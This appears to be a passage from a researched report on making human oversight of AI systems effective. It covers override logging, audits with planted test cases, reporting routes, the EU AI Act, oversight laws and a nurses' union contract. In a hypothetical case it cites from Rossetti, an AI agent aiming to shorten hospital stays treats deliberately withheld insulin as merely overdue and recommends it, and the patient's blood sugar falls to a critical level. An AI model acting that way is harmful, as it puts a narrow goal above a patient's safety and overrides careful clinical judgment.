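| Comparison | Before and after the launch | Hospitals with the programme and those still waiting for it | Randomly assigned units |
| Deaths without the system | 23.1% of high-risk patients | 20.4% of patients over the threshold | 0.95% of all patients |
| Deaths with the system | 18.6% | 15.8% | 0.55% |
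| Main rival explanation | Other changes in the same period | A wider change in culture | Any prominent warning might have worked |

None of these studies isolates what the people contributed, because each hospital introduced the software and the human response together. A hospital group could test this by randomly sending the same alerts directly to the ward or through a screening nurse, and comparing patient outcomes.

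### Turning overrides into a test

An organisation that cannot run a trial can still learn from its record of overrides, but only if staff enter meaningful reasons. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined more than four million overridden medication alerts at two Saudi hospitals. Staff gave no reason for 37.7 percent of them. For another 43.3 percent they picked "physician approved override" from a menu, which records who decided but not why. They typed a reason in fewer than one case in 200, and 68 percent of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

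Better override records can show whether staff disagreed with an alert or only postponed acting on it. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode about 60 percent of the blood pressure alerts for kidney patients. Their most common reasons were that they would measure the pressure again, review the chart or talk to the patient, none of which means the alert was wrong. Some written comments were more useful, for example that a patient could not tolerate the recommended drug.

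Reviews can turn up mundane faults. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a suicide-risk alert that responded to any diagnosis of depression on a patient's problem list, whatever had brought the patient to hospital. In Allegheny County, someone could have checked the scores of twenty reports that staff had investigated despite low scores against the families' records. That might have exposed the missing history long before 2019.

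The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, recommends much of this in *Human review*. It says organisations should log what reviewers decided and what they considered, and test the process on a sample of decisions. They can also try "mystery shopping", giving reviewers deliberately misleading information to see whether they disagree with it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading individual cases as well as counting corrections.

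### One month in a welfare office

In this invented example, a program recommends stopping payment on 1,000 benefit claims in a month. Caseworkers override 100 of the recommendations and accept the other 900. A senior colleague rechecks a random half of the overrides and a tenth of the acceptances, using payslips and bank records, without knowing what the caseworker decided.

| | Claims | Rechecked | What the recheck finds | Estimate for the month |
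|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 100 | 50 | 30 corrected an error, 20 introduced one | 60 errors corrected, 40 introduced |
| Acceptances | 900 | 90 | 9 let an error through | 90 errors missed |

The program was therefore wrong in about 150 of the 1,000 cases, and caseworkers caught 60 of those errors, or 40 percent. They also wrongly overrode 40 of the 850 correct recommendations, nearly 5 percent, so they prevented a net total of about 20 errors. An office that reviewed only its overrides would have missed its largest problem, the 90 people who wrongly lost a payment because a caseworker agreed with the program. Because the sample was so small, the true number could be anywhere from about 50 to 160 rather than 90.

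The reviewer next sorts the overrides by reason. In 18 of the 30 good ones, the program had counted the same employer twice. That suggests about 36 such cases a month among the overrides alone and gives the software team a specific fault to fix. Most of the 20 bad overrides involve self-employed people whose accounts the caseworkers misread, so the office arranges training. The reviewer also tells each caseworker how the rechecked claims turned out, which they would otherwise rarely learn.

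The office then adds 20 fictitious claims to the queue, each with a wrong recommendation and enough evidence in the file to show the error. Caseworkers catch seven, or 35 percent, which is close to the estimate from real claims. The errors have to be plausible, unlike the squirrel spies that Axon plants in police reports. Staff should know about the tests, but not which claims are fictitious. Managers should use the results to improve the check, not to rank individuals. Otherwise, caseworkers may learn to spot the fictitious claims and neglect the real ones.

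At 20 minutes each, rechecking 140 claims a month takes about 47 hours, a little over one person's working week. In Poland, agreement was the easier choice. To avoid this, the office could ask for one sentence explaining each override and each of a random selection of acceptances.

### Reporting a fault to someone who must answer

An override settles only one claim, so a caseworker who realises that the program keeps counting employers twice also needs a way to report the fault. The nurses Tucker and Edmondson studied rarely reported the causes of problems, so a form for AI faults should be quick to complete, with only a case number, the program's output and the evidence against it. A named person should have to reply by a set date.

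That person, or someone they can reach quickly, also needs the power to suspend the program for the affected claims. Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi (2025), in *Human Resilience in the AI Era*, note that detecting a problem has limited value when nobody is authorised to pause the system or redirect a case. They also warn that a team can seem well coordinated while every difficult case goes to the same specialist. Such a team still depends on one person, and the remedy is to train at least one more colleague to do that work.

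Some organisations would rather improve their "safety culture" than create posts and procedures. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to warn against treating culture as a component to install, like an operating system. A company can appoint an official critic and still ignore the criticism. In experiments with an assigned devil's advocate, dissent had little effect when it was insincere or the others saw it as a formality. Several engineers warned against launching Challenger in the cold, but their warnings did not stop the launch.

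Kroll and colleagues conclude that dissenters need protection, standing and a real capacity to affect decisions, and that an organisation has to agree beforehand to treat certain concerns as decisive. At Adam Hart's hospital, such an agreement might have put an order for emergency fluids on hold whenever a nurse objected, until a physician had examined the patient. Hart would not have needed to win an argument with his supervisor. The hold would delay treatment for some patients who needed the fluids at once, so the hospital would also have to make sure that a physician could come within minutes.

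The argument relies mainly on disasters, and other organisations with equally poor cultures may have avoided them by luck. It is also a reason not to expect too much of the roles and logs described here, because managers can set them up and then ignore them.

### When writing a practice down spoils it

Formalising a good habit can turn it into box-ticking. CONCERN's useful signal comes from entries that nurses choose to make. Rossetti calls the charting that hospitals require for every patient "noise", because it looks much the same whether or not a nurse is worried. If a hospital reacted to the trial by ordering hourly notes on every patient, its records would be fuller but the warnings would probably get worse. Nurses seem to have known which entries mattered when hospitals relaxed their charting rules during the COVID-19 pandemic. They kept recording essential information such as vital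 signs and made fewer routine entries, such as whether a patient's arm band was on.

Written rules can also remove the flexibility that protects people. In a hypothetical case from Rossetti, a patient is due insulin before a meal, but the meal is late. The nurse holds back the insulin and offers crackers, because insulin without food could make the patient's blood sugar dangerously low. An AI agent with the goal of shortening hospital stays treats the dose only as overdue under the protocol, not as deliberately withheld for the patient's safety, and recommends it to a junior doctor. The doctor gives the insulin, and the patient's blood sugar falls to a critical level.

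This objection is a reason to be selective about what to write down. An organisation should formally set aside time for checking, give workers the authority to depart from the system, and require a record of what happened, because workers cannot secure these alone. It should leave open how they judge a case, including what they read first, whom they call and which details make them suspicious. Duke came close to this with its sepsis nurses, who had to read the record but could approach a busy physician in their own way.

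However, a short checklist is safer than relying on each nurse to think of an error that is well known, dangerous and easy to look for, like the one Hart caught. And workers should be free to use their own judgment only for reasons a colleague could confirm, so they could not leave out women to please an employer, as coaches did in Rotterdam.

Managers can also test whether a written check has become a formality. If the log stays full but staff catch fewer of the fictitious claims, they are filling in the form without doing the check, and more paperwork is unlikely to help. Staff may need more time, or the form may include items that never affect a decision.

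Formal roles remain easier to abolish than habits, as the Australian compliance officers discovered. Nurses will worry about their patients whatever the budget, but 4.2 response nurses at each of Kaiser's 21 hospitals come to about 88 salaries that could be cut. On a quiet night, some of those nurses will appear to have nothing to do.

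## Laws, contracts and professional rules that protect the check

Kaiser pays for its response nurses and could cut them in a single budget. A law, union contract or professional rule can make a check harder to remove because it gives someone outside management grounds to object. How much it protects the check depends on what it guarantees the worker and who can enforce it.

### What the EU AI Act asks of an overseer

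The European Union's AI Act sets detailed rules for human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. These systems include many used in policing and welfare, and AI in regulated products such as many medical devices. The Act divides responsibility between the *provider*, usually the company that developed the system, and the *deployer*, the agency or hospital that uses it.

Article 14 is mainly about design. The amended text, set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as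 well as the necessary support". A deployer that has reason to think the system is dangerous must suspend use and tell the provider and the regulator.

If these rules had applied when Polish job centres profiled the unemployed, the five-minute interviews might still have been lawful. Any clerk could already change a profile, and the ministry could have trained clerks to interpret the result. The Act sets no minimum time per case and no maximum caseload, and Article 26 preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. A regulator could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time. The provider could also specify a review time in its instructions, which the deployer must follow, but a company selling a time-saving product has little reason to.

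The rules on records also have gaps. High-risk systems must log events automatically, and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. For most systems, the Act does not list the overseer's decision among the events to record. Six months is also short compared with the fault in Allegheny County's risk scores, which lasted about two and a half years. An agency that kept logs for only the minimum period would have lost most of the evidence by the time anyone investigated.

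The Act is stricter about remote facial recognition. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, whereas in Romford either of two reviewers could start a stop alone. But EU or national lawmakers who consider this requirement disproportionate can waive it for police and border officers. After a retrospective search, police may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the match, and they must document each search in the case file. The detectives in St. Louis could have replied that they also had a witness, although they had steered him. The record in the case file might therefore have been the more useful safeguard.

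Older European data protection law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that this rule concerns whether a human took part, while the AI Act's standard of effective oversight requires more than a person's presence. The European Commission took a similar view in draft guidelines open for consultation until June 2026. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot overturn the output.

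None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that the amendment postponing them took effect on 27 July 2026. Duties for the listed high-risk uses, such as policing and public benefits, now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Lawmakers also softened a separate duty on training. Under the recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), organisations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it reaches a sufficient level.

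The EU AI Act might not cover a system like Robodebt, because the Act's recitals exclude software that only executes rules written by people. Robodebt's central rule divided a person's annual income evenly across fortnights.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that such rules can do harm even when lawmakers mean well. The study covers 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input.

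Green first argues that people cannot do what these policies assume. An agency can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone rubber-stamp them. Giving staff real discretion may not help, because people often reject accurate advice and follow inaccurate advice. American judges, for example, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher towards Black defendants than white ones with the same score. Policies that call for meaningful oversight usually want the reviewer to understand the system and consider other information. But explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and automation bias persists after training. Staff are also poorly matched to the task, because agencies ask them to judge the predictions of an algorithm bought for predicting better than they do.

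His second claim is that ineffective oversight makes a bad system easier to defend, because managers can credit the algorithm when it works and blame the operator when it fails. After Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, the police chief said that facial recognition had not failed and blamed a "horrible investigation", though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Allegheny County made a milder defense of its tool in 2019, the year it fixed its faulty scores. It said the tool had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because workers were willing to use their discretion. The screeners did compensate for many of the errors, but the county had no evidence of that at the time.

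Green would keep the human reviewer but require an agency to justify in writing, before anything else, why an algorithm suits the decision at all. Decisions that need a great deal of individual judgment would stay with people if the algorithm was untrustworthy. To combine human judgment with an algorithm, the agency would have to show by experiment, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, that staff could oversee the algorithm and that decisions improved. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve surveillance technology. The agency would keep monitoring the human oversight after launch.

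The AI Act requires much less. Under Article 27, public bodies must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, describe their oversight measures and notify the regulator. The article does not require them to show that the measures work or to get the regulator's approval before first use.

The best reply to Green is that staff can oversee an algorithm when they have information it lacks, as the Allegheny screeners did. He mentions the study of those screeners only as an exception. *Keeping an Eye on AI* treats effective oversight as something organisations have to design deliberately, often shared among several people, and judges it by whether it makes harm less frequent and less severe. On that view, many of the failures Green describes are evidence of badly arranged oversight.

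Later evidence is mixed. The European Commission's experiment with bankers and recruiters supports Green's doubts, while the Colorado child protection trial suggests that staff can use a score well. Whether oversight works seems to depend on how it is arranged, which strengthens the case for making agencies test it, as Green demands. The reply does not weaken his point about blame, since better checking by detectives would not make a police chief more accountable for buying a poor system.

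His proposed tests need some changes. An online volunteer has no caller to question and no file to open, so a tool that would work well at a hotline could fail a laboratory test. The tests would also have to be large. Suppose staff review 1,000 cases and the program is wrong in 50. If they catch 30 of those errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46 to 72 percent, so the agency could not be confident that they catch even half. Planting more errors would give a more precise figure, but it might make staff more alert than usual. Using a tool on randomly chosen cases first, as Colorado did, would produce better evidence without making everyone wait for any benefit.

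### Turning careful police work into a duty

California now requires some of what careful officers already do when AI drafts their reports. Under Senate Bill 524, in effect since January 2026, a police report that AI wrote in whole or in part must say so and name the program. The officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are correct. The department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report, along with a record of who used the program and which recordings the program used.

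The disclosure lets a department search for its AI-drafted reports, as the Palm Beach County sheriff's office did. The saved draft lets a defence lawyer see whether a disputed phrase came from the program or the officer. But the law does not require anyone to compare drafts with final reports routinely, so a department could keep every draft and never learn how often its officers miss errors. Having to sign a report also does not give an officer more time to read it.

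British police have guidance instead of a comparable law. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, published its guidance on building AI tools in June 2025. The College's *Ongoing monitoring* (2025) advises officers to remember that humans make the decisions, and to use professional judgment about when to follow or depart from AI recommendations. Each force has to set the level of human oversight for each tool and give users a way to raise concerns. Chief constables answer for the technology they authorise, though officers remain responsible for how they use it.

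The companion page on commissioning, *Scoping, risk and commissioning*, comes closer to protecting the reviewer's time. It tells forces to budget for the cost of the human reviewer and to ask whether they have the capacity to act on a faster flow of risk assessments. It also advises them to check that prosecutors and social services will accept AI-assisted witness statements or safeguarding reports. Polish officials would have benefited from asking similar questions about their clerks. But the page is guidance, and a force that underestimates the reviewer's workload may face no penalty.

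The guidance is also easy to overlook when someone types a question into a general-purpose assistant, because it was written mainly for forces that build or buy a dedicated tool. In the West Midlands case, the force sent out its advice about the nonexistent football match four months after the guidance appeared.

### A nurse's right to disagree

In September 2026, California came close to giving nurses a protected right to override AI advice. Assembly Bill 2575 would have covered *clinical decision support systems*, software that helps staff decide on a patient's care. According to the California State Assembly's *AB 2575* (2026), an analysis of the bill as amended in April, employers would have had to tell staff that they could override a system when their professional judgment called for it. The bill's sponsor, Liz Ortega, and the union National Nurses United also presented the bill as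 protection against retaliation.

The bill's liability rule addressed what Elish calls the moral crumple zone. According to the bill summary published by CalMatters, a hospital or developer whose system had allegedly harmed a patient could not have argued that a worker's failure to override the system broke the chain of legal responsibility. The patient would still have had to prove the rest of the case.

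In California, a mandatory notice could have settled the disagreement between Melissa Beebe and UC Davis over whether she was free to override a sepsis alert, but it would not have made her judgment right.

Opponents thought the bill protected clinicians too much. One critic told Capitol Weekly that it would shield a clinician from remedial action even if the override harmed a patient. Ortega replied that nurses would still have to meet the standard of care, and that they currently risk blame if they follow a bad recommendation and retaliation if they reject it. The critic's concern is reasonable, since overrides can introduce errors. A law could address that concern by protecting honest and competent disagreement while leaving negligence open to discipline.

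Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September. He signed another bill, AB 1979, which keeps professional judgment with clinicians, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment* says the bill stops health facilities from using AI to independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves for licensed staff. AB 1979 therefore keeps a nurse in the process but does not protect her when she disagrees. Johnson's *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (2026) reports that Newsom also signed rules limiting how employers can use AI to fire, overrule or monitor workers. Those rules may help some nurses indirectly.

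Other American measures offer little protection so far. A federal Right to Override Act would stop employers from punishing health workers who challenge AI recommendations, according to congress.wiki's summary. LegiScan's *Right to Override Act* (2025) shows no action since the bill went to a Senate committee in October 2025. An Illinois bill to keep AI decision support under a nurse's control went to the House Rules Committee in February 2026, the last action listed by the Illinois General Assembly. Washington State has had a law in effect since June, but WSNA's *Sorry AI, you can't call yourself a nurse* (2026) describes it as reserving nursing titles and services for licensed humans, which does not help a nurse overrule a chatbot.

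### What the contract secured at Montefiore

Nurses at Montefiore, a hospital in the Bronx, returned to work in February 2026 after a 41-day strike, with a contract that covered AI. Under the contract, if "artificial intelligence technology causes a diminishment" in staffing or undermines nurses' ability to care for patients, the hospital is supposed to meet the union to avoid those effects, according to *Bronx Hospital Laid Off 12 Nurses to Replace Them With Outsourced AI* (Hughes, 2026).

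On 28 May, 12 nurses at Montefiore, a hospital in the Bronx, received letters saying that their jobs would end on 12 July. One of them, Marilyn Shuler, had worked there for 39 years. According to World Socialist Web Site's *Montefiore moves to eliminate 12 Bronx nursing positions in AI restructuring* (2026), the nurses did *utilization review*, which meant reading patients' records, assembling the medical case for treatment and appealing when insurers refused to pay. They checked insurers' decisions more than the output of a hospital algorithm, but insurers use automation too. In a 2025 American Medical Association survey cited in the article, 60 percent of physicians were concerned that AI was increasing, or would increase, insurers' refusals to authorise treatment.

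The union says the hospital replaced the nurses with AI from the company Datavant without meeting the union first, which would breach the contract. The Next Web's *Medical AI was meant to help* reports that Montefiore calls the union's account "inaccurate and misleading" and says the change involves a nonclinical paperwork programme. Hughes adds that Montefiore's executives say they do not know exactly which technology Datavant uses, so the AI clause may not apply. The union's grievance, its formal complaint under the contract, was still unresolved in early December.

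The hospital's argument exposes a weakness in the clause, which depends on whether AI caused the job losses. The nurses lost their jobs whether Datavant uses a language model, older software or clerks in another city. An employer that outsources the work can also leave the technical details to a contractor and say it does not know them. Calling the programme nonclinical might help Montefiore with the part of the clause about patient care, but not with the part about staffing.

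As reported, the clause promises only a meeting about avoiding the effects, so winning the grievance might not save the posts, though an arbitrator might order a remedy for a breach. The World Socialist Web Site, which is hostile to the union's leadership, goes too far in saying the layoffs prove that the contract contains no meaningful protection. The grievance is still pending, and without the clause the nurses would have had less to contest. Beebe says a similar right to talks got her union few clear answers about the BioButton.

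A stronger clause would cover any automation or outsourcing that removes a check, and require notice and an explanation of the technology before the employer signs a contract. It could also keep the existing staff in place until the parties had tested the replacement on the same cases. Hospitals would object that this slows useful changes and cost cutting, and sometimes they would be right. Other unions are negotiating their own terms, and nurses at Allegheny General Hospital won AI "guardrails" in a new contract, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026).

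Job protection matters for people in formal oversight roles too. The Mayo Clinic hired Traci Tamiko Eto in 2023 to help build safeguards for its AI. She alleges in a lawsuit that the clinic demoted and then fired her for raising concerns. According to The Next Web, she claims that a team deleted unflattering test results for an AI assistant whose error rate had at one point reached 67 percent. Mayo says it is committed to responsible AI, and no court has tested her allegations.

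### Who can enforce each protection

The table shows what each instrument offers the person doing the check, and who could act if an employer ignored it.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | What it secures | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties begin in December 2027 and August 2028 | Authority, training and system logs | National regulators |
| California's police report law | In effect | Disclosure, a signed review and the first draft | Mainly courts, when a report matters to a case |
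| California's AB 2575 | Vetoed | Authority, protection from retaliation and liability for hospitals and developers | Workers and injured patients, had it passed |
| College of Policing guidance | Published in June 2025 | Room for professional judgment, and advice to budget for the reviewer | Chief constables, within their own forces |
| Montefiore contract | Grievance pending | A meeting about AI's effects on staffing and care | The union |

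People outside the organisation can enforce most of these, but only if they know something has gone wrong. Under the AI Act, people affected by a system can complain to a regulator and seek an explanation of an important decision, according to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025). The Act also protects whistleblowers. But people won't complain that a caseworker skipped the check if they never find out. Deployers must tell people when a high-risk system helps to make a decision about them, which at least gives them a reason to ask about it. A union can act sooner because its members know when a job is disappearing, but its duty is to them, and their interests can differ from the public's. Detroit's settlement on facial recognition is unusual because both an audit and a federal court back it.

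None of the five rules guarantees reviewers a minimum amount of time. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) calls the design of the overseer's job an overlooked but critical part of oversight, and most of these rules do not address it. Legislators may hesitate to set a minimum because cases differ so much. A social worker might need two minutes for one draft and an hour for the next.

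Lawmakers have regulated workloads before. California has set minimum nurse-to-patient ratios for hospitals since 2004, even though patients' needs vary. A limit on the number of AI outputs one person may review in a shift would be similarly crude, and an agency would have to hire more reviewers or use the system less. But an inspector could count the cases, which is easier than deciding whether a clerk with five minutes had "necessary support".
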